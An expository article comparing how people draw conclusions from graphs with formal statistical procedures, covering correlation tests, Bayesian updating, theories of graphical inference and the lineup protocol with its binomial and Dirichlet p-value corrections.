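# Human inference from graphs compared with automated statistical inference

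## Drawing conclusions from graphs and from formal procedures

Graphical inference means drawing a conclusion about the process that produced a set of data by looking at a plot of them. An economist does this when she concludes from a line chart that unemployment is rising and not just fluctuating, and so does a doctor who sees two recovery curves separate and concludes that the drug made the difference. Statisticians also have formal procedures for such questions, such as significance tests and Bayesian updates. These are fixed calculations that give the same answer to anyone who runs them on the same data. Since a person and a procedure can work from the same numbers, researchers can compare their conclusions and, where they know the truth, count how often each is right.

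Hullman and Gelman (2021), in *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*, argued that designers of data software need a theory of how people reason from graphs. They called on researchers to test the predictions of such theories, for instance about how much people revise their beliefs when they see new data.

### One scatterplot, two answers

A scatterplot might show nightly hours of sleep against weekly hours of exercise for 30 adults, with the points sloping slightly upward. The question is then whether the trend is real.

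The 30 adults in the plot are a sample, and the question is about the population, meaning everyone they are supposed to represent. Even if exercise and sleep were unrelated in the population, the points for almost any 30 people would tilt up or down at least slightly by chance.

A viewer looking at a scatterplot of exercise and sleep judges the trend by eye. She compares the slope of the points with their scatter, may imagine how the plot would look if there were no relationship, and notices whether the trend depends entirely on two or three people at the far right. She also draws on what she already knows about exercise and sleep. Hullman and Gelman point out that a single scatterplot supports many judgements at once, about clumping or skewness as well as trend, and that some of them concern expectations the viewer did not know she had until the data violated them.

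The t-test for a correlation answers one question only. It starts from the correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Suppose r is 0.40. The null hypothesis is that the correlation in the population is zero. LibreTexts' *Hypothesis Test for a Correlation Using t Test* gives the formula, in which n is the number of points:

t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

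Here t is 0.40 × √(28 / 0.84), or 2.31. The analyst compares this with the t-distribution with n − 2 = 28 degrees of freedom, which describes how t varies from sample to sample when the null hypothesis is true. The p-value is about 0.03, which means that if the null hypothesis were true, about 3% of samples would give a t at least this far from zero in either direction. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the trend arose by chance. OpenStax's *Testing the Significance of the Correlation Coefficient* follows the usual convention of rejecting the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, so the correlation is significant. With 15 people and the same r, t falls to 1.57 and the p-value rises to about 0.14, which is not significant, although a viewer who went by the tilt alone would reach the same conclusion in both cases.

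Permutation testing gives a p-value without a formula for the distribution of t. *What are the most important statistical ideas of the past 50 years?* (Gelman and Vehtari, 2021) lists it among the methods that greater computing power made popular. The analyst shuffles one variable at random, which breaks any link between it and the other. In the sleep example, the analyst randomly reassigns the 30 sleep figures among the 30 people, computes r, and repeats this a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which r is at least as far from zero as 0.40. A plot of one shuffled dataset is a null plot, in which any pattern is due to chance. A lineup hides the plot of the real data among null plots.

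The t-test relies on assumptions that its formula does not check. According to the OpenStax textbook, the relation in the population must be a straight line, the values of y must be normally distributed around that line with the same spread everywhere, the errors must be independent, and the data must come from a well-designed random sample or experiment. The textbook also says to use the fitted line for prediction only if r is significant and the scatterplot shows a linear trend, so even the textbook version of the formal procedure includes an inference from a graph.

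### Errors, leanings and prior beliefs

A false positive, or Type I error, is the conclusion that a pattern is real when it arose by chance. At the 0.05 threshold, the t-test makes this error in 5% of samples from a population with no correlation, if its assumptions hold. Power is the probability of detecting a real pattern, which depends on the pattern's size. With 30 people, the test detects a population correlation of 0.40 about 60% of the time, but a correlation of 0.20 less than 20% of the time. A non-significant result from 30 people is therefore poor evidence that exercise and sleep are unrelated.

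A statistician can calculate the power of a test, but has to measure the power of human judgment by showing people plots and recording what they conclude. Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2014), in *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference*, examined the results of several such studies, in which paid online workers judged lineups. Skill varied substantially between people, while demographic characteristics made no great difference. An estimate of the power of visual inference therefore means little unless we know who judged the plots and how many people's answers the researchers combined.

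Error rates also combine sensitivity, which is how well answers track the evidence, with response bias, which is the way answers lean when the evidence is neutral. A comparison should separate the two. Suppose a researcher shows Ana and Ben 100 scatterplots, 50 from a population with a correlation and 50 from a population without one. Ana answers "real" to 40 of the plots with a true correlation and to 20 of the others, while Ben answers "real" to 30 and 10. Ana has more power and Ben makes fewer false positives, but each is right 70 times. Their sensitivity is also the same, at about 1.1 on the standard index from signal detection theory, which converts the two rates of "real" answers to normal scores and takes the difference. They differ in response bias, because Ana leans towards "real" and Ben towards "chance".

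The threshold of a significance test works much like Ben's caution. Moving it from 0.05 to 0.01 reduces both false positives and power without improving the test's ability to tell a real trend from an accidental one. When the true correlations are all 0.40, Ben and the t-test both detect about 60% of them, but Ben's false positive rate is 20% and the test's is 5%. If Ben became strict enough to lower his rate to 5%, he would detect only about 29% of the true correlations under the same signal detection model. The test is therefore more sensitive than Ben here, and advising him to be more careful would not close the gap.

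A Bayesian calculation, unlike the t-test or this scoring, takes account of what people knew beforehand. It uses Bayes' rule to combine a prior, the analyst's belief about a quantity before seeing the data, with the data to give a posterior, the belief afterwards. An analyst might expect from earlier studies that a correlation is near zero, with about a two-in-three chance that it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. If both variables have a standard deviation of 1, the slope of the fitted line equals the correlation, 0.40, and its standard error is 0.17. If the analyst treats that standard error as known and the prior and likelihood as normal curves, the data get 57% of the weight and the prior gets the rest. The posterior centres on 0.23, with a 96% probability that the correlation is positive. An analyst with a flat prior, one that favours no value over another, would stay at 0.40 and put the probability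 at 99%, and would be reasoning just as correctly. A viewer who says "probably a weak trend" may have read the plot badly, or may have read it well and started out sceptical, and nobody can tell which without asking what she believed at the start.

### Exploratory, rough confirmatory and confirmatory analysis

In the example, somebody looked at the plot first and ran the test afterwards. John Tukey, the American statistician who did most to establish exploratory data analysis as a subject, thought this order mattered a good deal. His *Styles of data analysis, and their implications for statistical computing* (1980) described exploration as detective work. The analyst looks for clues, and a good tool turns up many, including some that later data will not support. Critical analysis, as he called it, then assesses the uncertainty of the clues with standard errors, tests and similar methods.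 He reserved the word "confirmatory" for critical analysis of unexplored data, where a theory, an earlier dataset or an advance plan determines what to compute.

By that usage, a t-test that an analyst runs on exercise and sleep because the plot showed a trend is critical analysis, not confirmation. The p-value of 0.03 overstates the evidence for the trend, since the analyst would not have run the test if the plot had shown none, and might have tested another pair of variables instead. Tukey added that such procedures measure only the uncertainty that shows up as differences within the data. If all 30 adults belong to the same gym, no calculation on their data will show how much they differ from other people, so somebody has to judge that.

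In *Data analysis, computation and mathematics*, Tukey (1972) listed three stages of analysis: exploratory analysis, which uses no probability; "rough confirmatory" analysis, which uses simple tools such as the sign test; and "mustering and borrowing strength", which uses the best robust methods, those that a few wild values cannot upset. Hullman and Gelman, who retell the scheme, describe the last stage simply as confirmatory testing. They quote the question to be answered at the rough stage: "With what accuracy are the appearances already found to be believed?" A coarse answer is enough to sort patterns into three groups: those so clear that there is usually no reason to analyse them further, marginal ones that deserve a careful test, and those so poorly defined that the analyst can forget them.

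A sample of 30 points illustrates the groups. At an r of 0.90, the points lie close to a line, t is about 11, and a test adds almost nothing to what anyone can see. At 0.05, the p-value is about 0.79 and the data show no pattern worth pursuing, although they are compatible with population correlations from about −0.3 to 0.4. The r of 0.40 falls in the marginal group, where a formal procedure is useful. Hullman and Gelman cite confounding, alongside noise, as a reason for giving up on a pattern. Confounding is a misleading association that arises because a third factor influences both variables, as age might if younger adults both exercised more and slept longer. It is the harder problem because a larger sample reduces noise but not confounding.

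On this account, a viewer often has to decide which patterns need a formal test. She can err by accepting a marginal pattern without testing it or by dismissing one that a test would have supported. Tukey also worried about how many patterns the analyst had looked at, or might have looked at, before settling on one, which viewers rarely keep track of.

Gelman (2025), in *"Exploratory data analysis" and "confirmatory data analysis" are the same thing*, rejects the division that Tukey's stages rest on. He argues that both kinds of analysis compare the observed data with hypothetical replications under a model, since an analyst can discover the unexpected only by having expected something. The remaining differences he sees are that exploration uses a display instead of a number and often leaves the reference model implicit. A reader of the post objected that a plot of x against y may suggest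 a straight line or a sine wave, which are different models, and quoted Tukey's 1962 remark that no other technique is as revealing in connection with many models at once.

Gelman can reply that each suggestion is still a departure from some expectation, so the objection does not refute him, but it identifies a practical difficulty in comparing people with procedures. A t-test has one stated null hypothesis, while a person viewing a graph has several unstated ones, so an experimenter who asks her only about the trend measures only part of what she does with the graph.

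### What counts as automated

Researchers have compared human viewers with three different kinds of automated inference. The most common is a fixed test, like the t-test above, which determines whether a result is significant at a threshold chosen in advance. It uses no knowledge of the subject matter, and its false positive rate is known as long as its assumptions hold.

Researchers use a Bayesian agent, a calculation that updates a stated prior by Bayes' rule, as a benchmark for human answers. It produces a whole posterior, so they can compare it with both a viewer's best guess and her confidence. Its answer depends on the prior, so *Trust Your Gut* (Koonchanok, Papka and Reda, 2024) used two agents. One started with the beliefs the participant had reported before seeing any data, and the other started with a flat prior.

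People can also be compared with a trained model that reads the plot, typically a neural network that learns from many labelled images of plots and then classifies new ones. Unlike a statistical test or a Bayesian agent, the model works from the picture, so the choice of axes or the size of the dots can affect it as it can affect a person. Its error rates also depend on how closely the training plots resemble the ones it later classifies. A finding that people did worse than the machine therefore means something different depending on whether the machine was a test, a Bayesian agent or a trained model.

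Tukey wrote in 1980 that it was still mainly people who decided what to do next in an analysis, and that displays best informed their decisions. He expected programs to eventually make some of these choices using numerical summaries of what the displays would have shown. For the near future, he wanted people to keep looking at the displays as well, especially for whatever the summaries left out.

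### Conditions for a fair comparison

The viewer and the procedure need the same data, but a viewer who sees "exercise" and "sleep" on the axes has information that the t-test lacks. An experimenter can remove the labels, or can measure what they convey and give that information to the procedure, as Koonchanok and colleagues did with their informed agent. Their participants set one slider for the most likely relationship between two variables and another for their confidence in it, saw a sample of 7, 15 or 30 points, and then set the sliders again. The agents received the same samples.

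Judging whether a person or a procedure has drawn the right conclusion also requires knowing the true relationship. When a viewer and a t-test disagree about 30 real adults, the disagreement alone does not show which of them is wrong. Researchers therefore usually generate the data from a process whose correlation they have fixed. Koonchanok and colleagues wanted plausible topics, so they asked 61 online workers what they believed about each relationship and used the average answers as the true values. Because these values match common opinion, the design favours anyone who starts from that opinion, including most participants and the agent given their beliefs, and puts the agent with the flat prior at a disadvantage.

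Finally, the experimenter has to state the goal, because the same answer can succeed by one standard and fail by another. Koonchanok and colleagues give the example of ice cream sales and shark attacks. A Bayesian agent shown a sample in which the two rise together moves some way towards a positive correlation, even if its prior was that there was none. A person may find the data absurd and become surer than before that there is no connection. Earlier researchers scored people by their distance from the Bayesian answer, and by that measure the person has made a mistake. If people are instead scored by their distance from the process that generated the data, and that process contains no correlation, the person has done better than the agent.

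The purpose of the analysis matters in a similar way. Lakens (2022), in *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions*, explains that Tukey required low rates of both false positives and missed effects before a conclusion could enter the body of scientific findings. An analyst who is only choosing which of 50 scatterplots to examine next can accept many more false positives. For that task, Ana might be the better person to ask, even though she answers "real" too readily for a journal.

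## Theories of graphical inference and what each predicts

To score a viewer's conclusion, researchers first need a theory of what she does when she looks at a graph. Three theories differ on this. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics*, equate seeing a pattern with rejecting a null hypothesis. Andrew Gelman, and later Hullman and Gelman, describe reading a graph as checking a model against imagined data. Yea-Seul Kim and colleagues (2019) treat it as a Bayesian update of belief.

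One histogram can illustrate all three. Hullman and Gelman plot the nightly sleep of 1,000 simulated users of a sleep-tracking app. The histogram looks roughly like a bell curve, except that fewer users sleep very long and more sleep between eight and nine hours. Suppose the mean is 7.0 hours, the standard deviation is 1.2, and five users sleep more than 9.5 hours. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would put about 19 users above 9.5 hours.

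### Seeing a pattern as rejecting a null hypothesis

Buja and colleagues treat the plot as the test statistic, the number a formal test computes from the data (t in the t-test), and the viewer as the test. On this theory, a person who notices that the sleep histogram has a short upper tail has rejected the hypothesis that sleep is normally distributed. Someone who sees skewness rejects symmetry, and someone who sees a slope in a scatterplot rejects independence.

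The analogy is imperfect because a viewer, unlike a t-test, has no target fixed in advance. Buja and colleagues therefore treat a plot as a large collection of test statistics, one for each feature a viewer might respond to. Nobody can list them all, but a viewer who describes what she saw reveals which feature led her to reject the null hypothesis.

A long list of possible features makes false positives more likely. If a viewer could respond to 20 independent features, and each had a 5% chance of looking unusual in pure noise, at least one would look unusual in 64% of null plots. The proposed remedy is to show her null plots as well as the real one and count how often she reports any discovery in the null plots. This measures her false positive rate for all the features together, without anyone having to list them. A lineup applies the same idea to a single dataset.

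Buja and colleagues treat the analyst as a black box that takes in plots and outputs discoveries. Their theory is about her error rates, not about what she imagines or calculates. They think experience and judgement are enough when the structure is strong, but that borderline cases need calibration.

### Checking a model against imagined data

Gelman's theory describes, at least roughly, what goes on in the viewer's mind. The viewer imagines data from a process that seems reasonable to her and compares them with the plotted data. Gelman (2003), in *A Bayesian Formulation of Exploratory Data Analysis and Goodness-of-fit Testing*, proposed using simulated data in this way as a reference for graphs.

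In the mathematical version, y stands for the observed data, here the 1,000 sleep times. The unknown parameters θ are the mean and standard deviation of the process behind them. The replicated data, y_rep, are another 1,000 sleep times that the same process could have produced. Stan's *Joint model representation*, a page in the manual of a programming language for Bayesian statistics, builds the model in three steps: draw θ from the prior, draw y given θ, and draw y_rep from the same distribution as y. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the joint distribution:

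p(y, θ, y_rep) = p(y|θ) p(θ) p(y_rep|θ)

The first two factors are the usual ingredients of Bayesian inference. The third adds the replicated data, in a formulation that Hullman and Gelman take from a 1996 paper by Gelman, Meng and Stern. Once the analyst has observed y, Bayes' rule gives the posterior p(θ|y). Averaging over it gives the posterior predictive distribution, which Vehtari writes in his lecture slides as an integral:

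p(y_rep|y) = ∫ p(y_rep|θ) p(θ|y) dθ

A computer usually approximates the integral by simulation. It draws a mean and standard deviation from the posterior, simulates 1,000 sleep times from them, and repeats this many times. Averaging over the posterior matters most in small samples. The standard error of the mean is only 0.04 hours with 1,000 users but would be 0.31 hours with 15, and the replicated histograms would differ much more from one another.

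The analyst can then compare a summary of the real data, T(y), with the same summary of the replicated data, T(y_rep). If T is the number of users who sleep more than 9.5 hours, fewer than 1% of the replicated datasets have a count of five or lower, so the normal model fits the upper tail badly. T can also be the whole histogram, which the viewer compares by eye.

Gelman (2004), in *Exploratory Data Analysis for Complex Models*, used both a plot and a count to check a model of how long appeals took in American death penalty cases. He plotted the real delays beside three datasets simulated from the fitted model, and the real delays for the earliest death sentences were visibly shorter than the simulated ones. To measure this mismatch, he counted the cases with delays of at least ten years. The real data had 26 such cases, while 200 simulated datasets had a median of 79 and all had more than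 26.

Computers produced the reference data in that example, but a viewer who has to imagine reference data may imagine the wrong kind. Gelman shows a map of the US counties with the highest death rates from kidney cancer, most of which are in the centre-west of the country. The counties with the lowest rates are there too, because many counties in that region have small populations, so their rates vary more by chance. Anyone who sees a regional cause in the first map is making a comparison that makes no statistical sense, because they are implicitly comparing it with a map on which every county is equally likely to be shaded.

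### Updating a belief

According to the third theory, a viewer revises a prior belief about some quantity when she sees the graph. Like Koonchanok and colleagues, Kim and colleagues asked people for their beliefs before and after showing them data, and compared the later beliefs with those that Bayes' rule gives.

For the sleep histogram, the quantity might be the share of people who sleep more than 9.5 hours. Suppose a viewer expects 2% and is as sure of this as if she had seen 500 people, 10 of whom slept that long. The histogram shows another 1,000 people, five of whom did. By Bayes' rule she should combine the two, which gives 15 out of 1,500, or 1.0%. If she answers 1.5%, she has moved only half as far as she should. A Bayesian agent with her prior would reach 1.5% after seeing 250 people with the same share of long sleepers as the histogram, so she has treated 1,000 people as if they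 were 250. Kim and colleagues call the 250 the perceived sample size.

The method depends on measuring the prior correctly. Hullman and Gelman warn that the way an experimenter asks for a prior affects the answer, and that being asked may make people think about their beliefs more than they otherwise would. The questioning, as well as the viewer's reasoning, could therefore produce a low perceived sample size.

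The theories make different predictions when an experimenter changes the example. If the histogram had followed the bell curve closely, with 19 people above 9.5 hours, the viewer would have no reason to reject a null hypothesis and no misfit to notice. She should still become surer that the share is near 2%, and only the updating theory predicts that change. The experimenter could also tell half of the viewers that the app sounds an alarm after nine hours of sleep. If viewers check models, those who know about the alarm should imagine histograms with a short upper tail and stop finding the real one odd. A test of normality would still reject the bell curve.

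Hullman and Gelman regard updating and model checking as complementary. Bayesian updating works within a model already chosen, while a model check can show that the model is wrong.

### Five expectations and questions

In comparing human with automated statistics, Hullman and Gelman announce "testable expectations" about graphical inference, but most of what follows is open questions. They give a clear direction only for conservative updating, which they discuss earlier in the paper, and they do not say what results would decide each point. The tests below are ones the theories suggest.

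1. Conservative updating (prediction). Hullman and Gelman take from behavioural economics the idea that people do not fully believe in the law of large numbers, and so revise their beliefs too little after large samples and too much after small ones. Perceived sample sizes above the true number for 15 users, and further and further below it for 150 and 1,500, would support the prediction. Answers that matched Bayes' rule at every size would count against it, as would errors that had nothing to do with size. Since the model-check theory does not imply this pattern, it would survive either result.

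2. When people check a model and when they only search for patterns (question). An experimenter could show histograms of the same shape and vary the number of users that they represent. A viewer who is checking a model should take the short tail more seriously with 5,000 users than with 50, while one who is only searching should report it equally often. Finding conditions that turn this sensitivity on and off would support the distinction. If viewers ignored sample size in every condition, it would be hard to maintain that they check models at all.

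3. The effect of changes to the display (question). The example that Hullman and Gelman give is animated bootstrap replicates. The software draws 1,000 users at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, plots them, and does this again and again, so that viewers can see which features persist. The authors suggest that bootstrapped displays might help analysts take account of uncertainty. In favour of that hope would be viewers who dropped more false patterns than true ones. If they became equally reluctant to report either, the animation would have changed their response bias and left their sensitivity where it was.

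4. The reference distributions that people assume (question, with a partial prediction). Hullman and Gelman expect roughly symmetric histograms to invite comparison with a bell curve. If so, viewers of unlabelled histograms should single out those that depart from a normal shape, even when all of them come from some other distribution. The idea would be in trouble if no single reference accounted for a viewer's choices. Newburger and Elmqvist (2023), in *Visualization According to Statisticians*, interviewed 18 professional statisticians, asked them to sketch how they pictured a t-test, and found that their mental models of inference were mostly visual. That is weak support, because the researchers had asked for a picture, and a statistician may not call one to mind when she glances at a histogram. Hullman and Gelman themselves doubt that experiments can fully recover an implicit reference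 distribution.

5. Agreement with causal support (question). Causal support is the log odds of one causal explanation over its rivals, given the data and the prior odds. If it describes how people reason from charts, their confidence in a cause should rise and fall with it from one dataset to the next. Confidence that changed with the colour or layout of a chart, while the data stayed the same, would count against it, and so would indifference to data that shifted the odds.

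### Whether a null test is a special case of a model check

Hullman and Gelman claim that the model-check view contains the null-test view as a special case. If the viewer takes the null hypothesis as her model and asks only whether the real plot stands out from the replicated ones, her model check is a null test. Gelman had already described his 2004 method as generalising earlier visual permutation tests to models with parameters. In *Exploratory Analysis and Its Malcontents*, a commentary on Hullman and Gelman's paper, Heer (2021) reports the special-case claim without disputing it.

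The containment also works in the other direction. Buja and colleagues list three ways to generate null data when the null hypothesis leaves some parameters open, and one of them is posterior predictive sampling. When they check a fitted model, that model is the null hypothesis. A blog post, *Gelman at the PSA* (2016), similarly argues that posterior predictive p-values follow essentially the same reasoning as ordinary error-based tests. Cook (2015), in *Data Visualization*, expresses the idea of an implicit reference in the language of testing, saying that the assumptions beneath a plot implicitly specify a null hypothesis.

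Gelman's stronger argument is about purpose. He wants to learn how the data depart from the model, and has little interest in whether they do. Hours of sleep can't be exactly normally distributed, because a normal distribution allows negative values. With enough users, a test would therefore reject normality whatever the histogram looked like, but he might learn something about the app or its users from the short upper tail. The two theories differ less on this point than they seem to, because Buja and colleagues also record what kind of feature the viewer noticed.

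A larger difference is in the error rates. Permuting the data gives an exact test of independence, so its false positive rate is known. Posterior predictive checks generally don't offer this, because the analyst uses the same data to fit the model and to test it. If she checks the mean of the sleep model under a flat prior, the replicated means centre on the observed mean of 7.0, and the p-value is 0.5. The p-value would also be 0.5 if the observed mean were 5.0, so this check can never reveal a misfit in the mean. For other summaries, a p-value of 0.05 need not correspond to a 5% false positive rate. Whether to call this miscalibration is controversial, and Gelman and the epidemiologist Sander Greenland took opposite sides over these checks in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014).

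The null test is formally a special case of the broader view, but its restrictions provide the guarantee that makes it useful for scoring people. To compare a viewer's false positive rate with a t-test's, a researcher needs a stated null hypothesis and properly generated null plots. Researchers who adopt the broader view can study what people notice and why, but they need another way to score those observations.

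### The problem of unobserved models

Some earlier accounts describe visual analysis as fitting intuitive models. Hullman and Gelman criticise these accounts for being hard to falsify. The accounts do not specify what an intuitive model consists of or how it changes during an analysis. The same objection applies to the implicit model check.

Suppose three people look at the sleep histogram. One remarks on the short tail, another on the excess between eight and nine hours, and the third sees nothing unusual. A defender of the theory can say that the first two compared the histogram with a bell curve and attended to different parts of it, while the third expected a skewed distribution or needed more evidence before speaking up. The theory can accommodate any answer because the reference distribution, the feature and the threshold are all free to vary. Hullman and Gelman loosen it further by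 calling the viewer's models "pseudo-statistical", meaning that the models may neglect probability and need not follow Bayes' rule.

The objection holds against the general claim that every graph is a model check, because Gelman introduced it as a way to formulate graphical displays, and no experiment could refute a formulation. Experiments could refute more specific versions. If the first viewer compares histograms with a bell curve, she should also reject a histogram whose tail is too long and accept one that is close to normal. A researcher could estimate her reference distribution and threshold from 20 histograms and use them to predict her answers to 20 more. The theory would fail for her if the estimates had to change with every plot. It would also explain little if a cruder rule, such as "report any visible lopsidedness", predicted her answers equally well.

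Researchers can also reduce the guesswork by asking viewers to state their expectations first, as Koonchanok and colleagues did with beliefs about correlations. In *"Exploratory data analysis" and "confirmatory data analysis" are the same thing*, Gelman advises analysts to make the reference model as explicit as possible, because clearer assumptions make problems easier to find. Analysts who did this would also leave a record that a psychologist could test.

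Hullman and Gelman reply that a theory of graphical inference need not be completely accurate to be useful. They want one that applies to many cases and provides a standard for recognising departures from sound statistical inference. They argue that without such a theory, researchers can hardly tell where their expectations have gone wrong. They also doubt that all users of analysis software imagine reference distributions, and concede that their proposals for software might overwhelm most analysts. Heer similarly reads the theory as a norm for evaluating behaviour or a guide to building tools.

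This defence works well for a benchmark, since Bayes' rule remains a useful standard even though people often depart from it. But the five items above mostly describe what people do, and the defence gives little support to claims of that kind. A benchmark also has to suit the task. Heer's examples of exploratory work include following a chain of transactions to investigate money laundering, which calls for logical inference but not necessarily for statistics. An investigator who traces the money correctly has done the job, even if she never imagined what the transactions would look like under some other model.

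## The lineup test, which turns a viewer's choice into a significance level

If seeing a pattern amounts to rejecting a null hypothesis, a researcher needs to know how often a viewer would see a pattern in pure noise. Buja and colleagues proposed two ways to measure this. In a lineup, the viewer tries to pick the real plot from among null plots, and her choice gives a p-value. In a "Rorschach", named after the inkblot test, she looks at null plots and the researcher counts the patterns she reports.

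The idea predates the software for it. In 1954, Elizabeth Scott and colleagues tested a model of how galaxies cluster by plotting about 2,700 fictitious galaxies and comparing the plot with a real photographic plate. They sampled from published tables of random numbers and drew the plot by hand.

### Running a lineup

The scatterplot of exercise and sleep for 30 adults can go through the whole protocol.

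1. The analyst states the null hypothesis, here that exercise and sleep are unrelated. She should derive it from the type of plot. SISBID's *Advanced plots and inference* (2025), a set of slides from a summer course on statistics for big data, warns against basing it on structure already seen in the data.
2. She generates the null plots, usually 19. For a scatterplot, she shuffles the sleep figures among the 30 people 19 times, as in a permutation test.
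3. She draws all 20 plots in the same style and puts the real one in a random position. If she gave the real data their own colour, they would stand out whatever they looked like, and as *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) points out, the display could no longer test whether they differ visibly from the null data.
4. She asks people who have not seen the real plot which of the 20 is the most different. She can be a viewer herself if software hides the position from her, but only once, because the second time she might recognise the plot.
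5. She counts how many viewers picked the real plot. She can also record their reasons, their confidence and how long they took.

Shuffling works when the null hypothesis is that two variables are unrelated. To check a fitted model, the analyst can simulate data from it instead. *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read* (2014) describes the usual method for a regression, which is to fit the null model to the real data and then draw new outcomes from a normal distribution, using the estimated coefficients and error variance. Errors in the estimates make the resulting null plots slightly wrong.

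Residual rotation avoids that problem for ordinary linear models. Residuals are the differences between the observed and fitted outcomes. The analyst draws random normal numbers, regresses them on the same predictors, and rescales the resulting residuals so that their sum of squares matches that of the real residuals. These null residuals have the same overall size as the real ones and the same lack of correlation with the predictors, so viewers can't use either feature to pick out the real plot. Buja and colleagues note that rotation, like shuffling, is exact, while more complex models generally need simulation.

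### The p-value for one viewer and for several

Suppose exercise and sleep are unrelated. The real dataset is then one more random pairing of 30 sleep values with 30 people, like the 19 shuffled ones, and the analyst has put it in a random position. Whatever rule the viewer follows, even "always choose the top left", she will pick the real plot with probability 1/m, where m is the number of plots. With 20 plots, that is 0.05. An analyst who rejects the null hypothesis whenever the viewer picks the real plot therefore has a false positive rate of 5%, the same as a t-test at the usual threshold. A more skilled viewer increases the test's power without changing its false positive rate.

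One viewer cannot give a p-value below 1/m, and few people would look carefully at 100 plots. Buja and colleagues recommend asking several viewers instead. If K viewers choose independently, and each has a 1/m chance of picking the real plot under the null hypothesis, the number of picks X follows a binomial distribution. The p-value for x picks is

P(X ≥ x) = Σ C(K, i) × (1/m)^i × (1 − 1/m)^(K − i), summed from i = x to K

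where C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i viewers from K. If two out of three viewers pick the real plot from 20, the p-value is about 0.007.

The Rorschach measures an analyst's false positive rate instead of fixing it. If she reports a discovery in 12 of 40 null plots, her rate for that kind of plot is about 30%. An analyst who knows that every plot is noise will be on her guard or stop paying attention, so Buja and colleagues want her to be unsure whether the real plot is in the series. They also suggest an informal version for training, in which analysts look at null plots before the real one to learn which accidental features tend to fool them.

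### Eleven viewers out of 73

In *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models*, Loy, Hofmann and Cook (2017) used lineups to decide what a model of exam results should contain. Their data covered 4,065 students at 65 schools in inner London. The plot had one line per school, showing how exam scores at about age 16 rose with reading scores at age 11. In the null model, the schools' lines could differ in height but not in slope.

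To make the null plots, Loy and colleagues simulated new exam scores from this model and drew the 65 lines again. The slopes in the null plots still varied because each school had a limited number of students, so viewers had to notice that the real lines varied more than chance would produce. The researchers had removed the titles, labels and units, so viewers did not know what the lines stood for.

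Of 73 online workers, 11 picked the real plot from the 20. If they had all guessed, an average of 73/20, or 3.65, would have picked it. The binomial probability of 11 or more correct picks is 0.00098, but Loy and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.0171, about 17 times as large. (The caption and the supplement give 10 of 68 for this lineup, where the text has 11 of 73. The binomial p-value for 10 of 68 is 0.002, also far below 0.0171.) There is a similar gap in an example from Majumder and colleagues, in which 12 of 72 viewers picked the real plot. They give a p-value of 0.0077, while the binomial formula gives about 0.0002.

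The binomial formula overstates significance because it treats the 73 viewers as independent trials, although they all looked at the same 20 plots. Even when the null hypothesis is true, one plot will look the oddest by chance, and many viewers will notice it. The real plot will therefore get many picks if it happens to be the oddest, and may get almost none if it isn't. Each viewer's chance of picking the real plot still averages 1/20 over all the lineups the analyst might have drawn, but within any one lineup the viewers' picks cluster on the same plots.

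Viewers' picks can bunch strongly on one plot, as they did in another lineup from the same study, about radon levels in Minnesota homes. None of the 65 viewers picked the real plot, and 29 of them picked the same null plot. If every viewer had picked at random from the 20 plots, some plot would get 29 or more picks less than once in a billion billion lineups. Had the real data happened to share that null plot's accidental feature, the binomial formula would have given overwhelming evidence against the null hypothesis even if it were true.

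### The Dirichlet correction

*Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference* (Vanderplas, Röttger and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which some plots can attract more interest than others. Each of the m plots has its own probability of being picked by a viewer, and these probabilities add up to 1. Under the null hypothesis, the set of probabilities is a random draw from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how even they are. When α is large, every probability is close to 1/m, and when α is small, one or two plots have most of the total.

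For a given set of probabilities the viewers do choose independently, so the number who pick the real plot is binomial, with that plot's own probability in place of 1/m. This probability follows a beta distribution with parameters α and (m − 1)α, whose mean is 1/m. Averaging the binomial over it gives a beta-binomial distribution. The manual page for *dVis*, a function in an R package for visual inference, writes it with the beta function, B. If b stands for (m − 1)α, the probability of x picks is

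P(X = x) = C(K, x) × B(α + x, b + K − x) / B(α, b)

The p-value is the sum of these terms from the observed count up to K.

With one viewer, the formula gives 1/m for any α, so the basic test needs no correction. With two viewers and 20 plots, the chance that both pick the real plot under the null hypothesis is 0.0025 according to the binomial formula, but 0.018 if α is 0.1. Agreement between viewers is weaker evidence when a chance feature of the plots could have led them to the same choice.

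For 11 picks out of 73, the corrected p-value is 0.012 if α is 5, 0.066 if α is 1, and 0.11 if α is 0.1. Whether the London result counts as significant at 0.05 therefore depends on α. Loy and colleagues got their 0.0171 from an earlier correction, from 2015, that also accounts for viewers seeing the same lineup.

Researchers can estimate α by showing people lineups that contain only null plots and measuring how unevenly their choices are spread across the plots. Li, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, collected a separate round of data mainly for this purpose. The estimate applies only to the kind of plot and null model used. Null maps may vary in appearance far more than null scatterplots, so a value of α estimated from one should not be used for the other without checking.

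The correction makes the p-value more accurate, but the result of a single lineup still depends on which null plots the computer drew. Loy and colleagues made five lineups with the same real plot of the London schools and a fresh set of 19 null plots each time. The share of viewers who picked the real plot ranged from 9% (6 of 66) to 21% (13 of 61), and two of the five lineups were significant at 0.05. Combining all five by simulation gave a p-value of 0.0022, which agreed with a standard likelihood ratio test. An analyst who had drawn only one lineup could easily have concluded that the slopes were all the same, so Loy and colleagues recommend using several sets of null plots.

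### Viewers, instructions and competing patterns

According to *Variations of Q-Q Plots* (2015), the chance that a viewer picks the real plot depends on the strength of the signal and on her visual ability. Differences in ability can decide whether a lineup reaches significance. Suppose 20 people judge a lineup of 20 plots. By the binomial formula, at least four must pick the real plot for significance at 0.05. If each has a 30% chance of picking it, at least four will do so about 89% of the time. If each has a 10% chance, which is still twice the rate of guessing, this falls to about 13%. A lineup may therefore fail to reach significance because the viewers have low visual ability, even when the real plot contains structure.

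Majumder and colleagues found that viewers judged lineups faster with practice, but not more accurately. Training in mathematical reasoning may matter more, since Loy and colleagues cite evidence that people with such training do significantly better.

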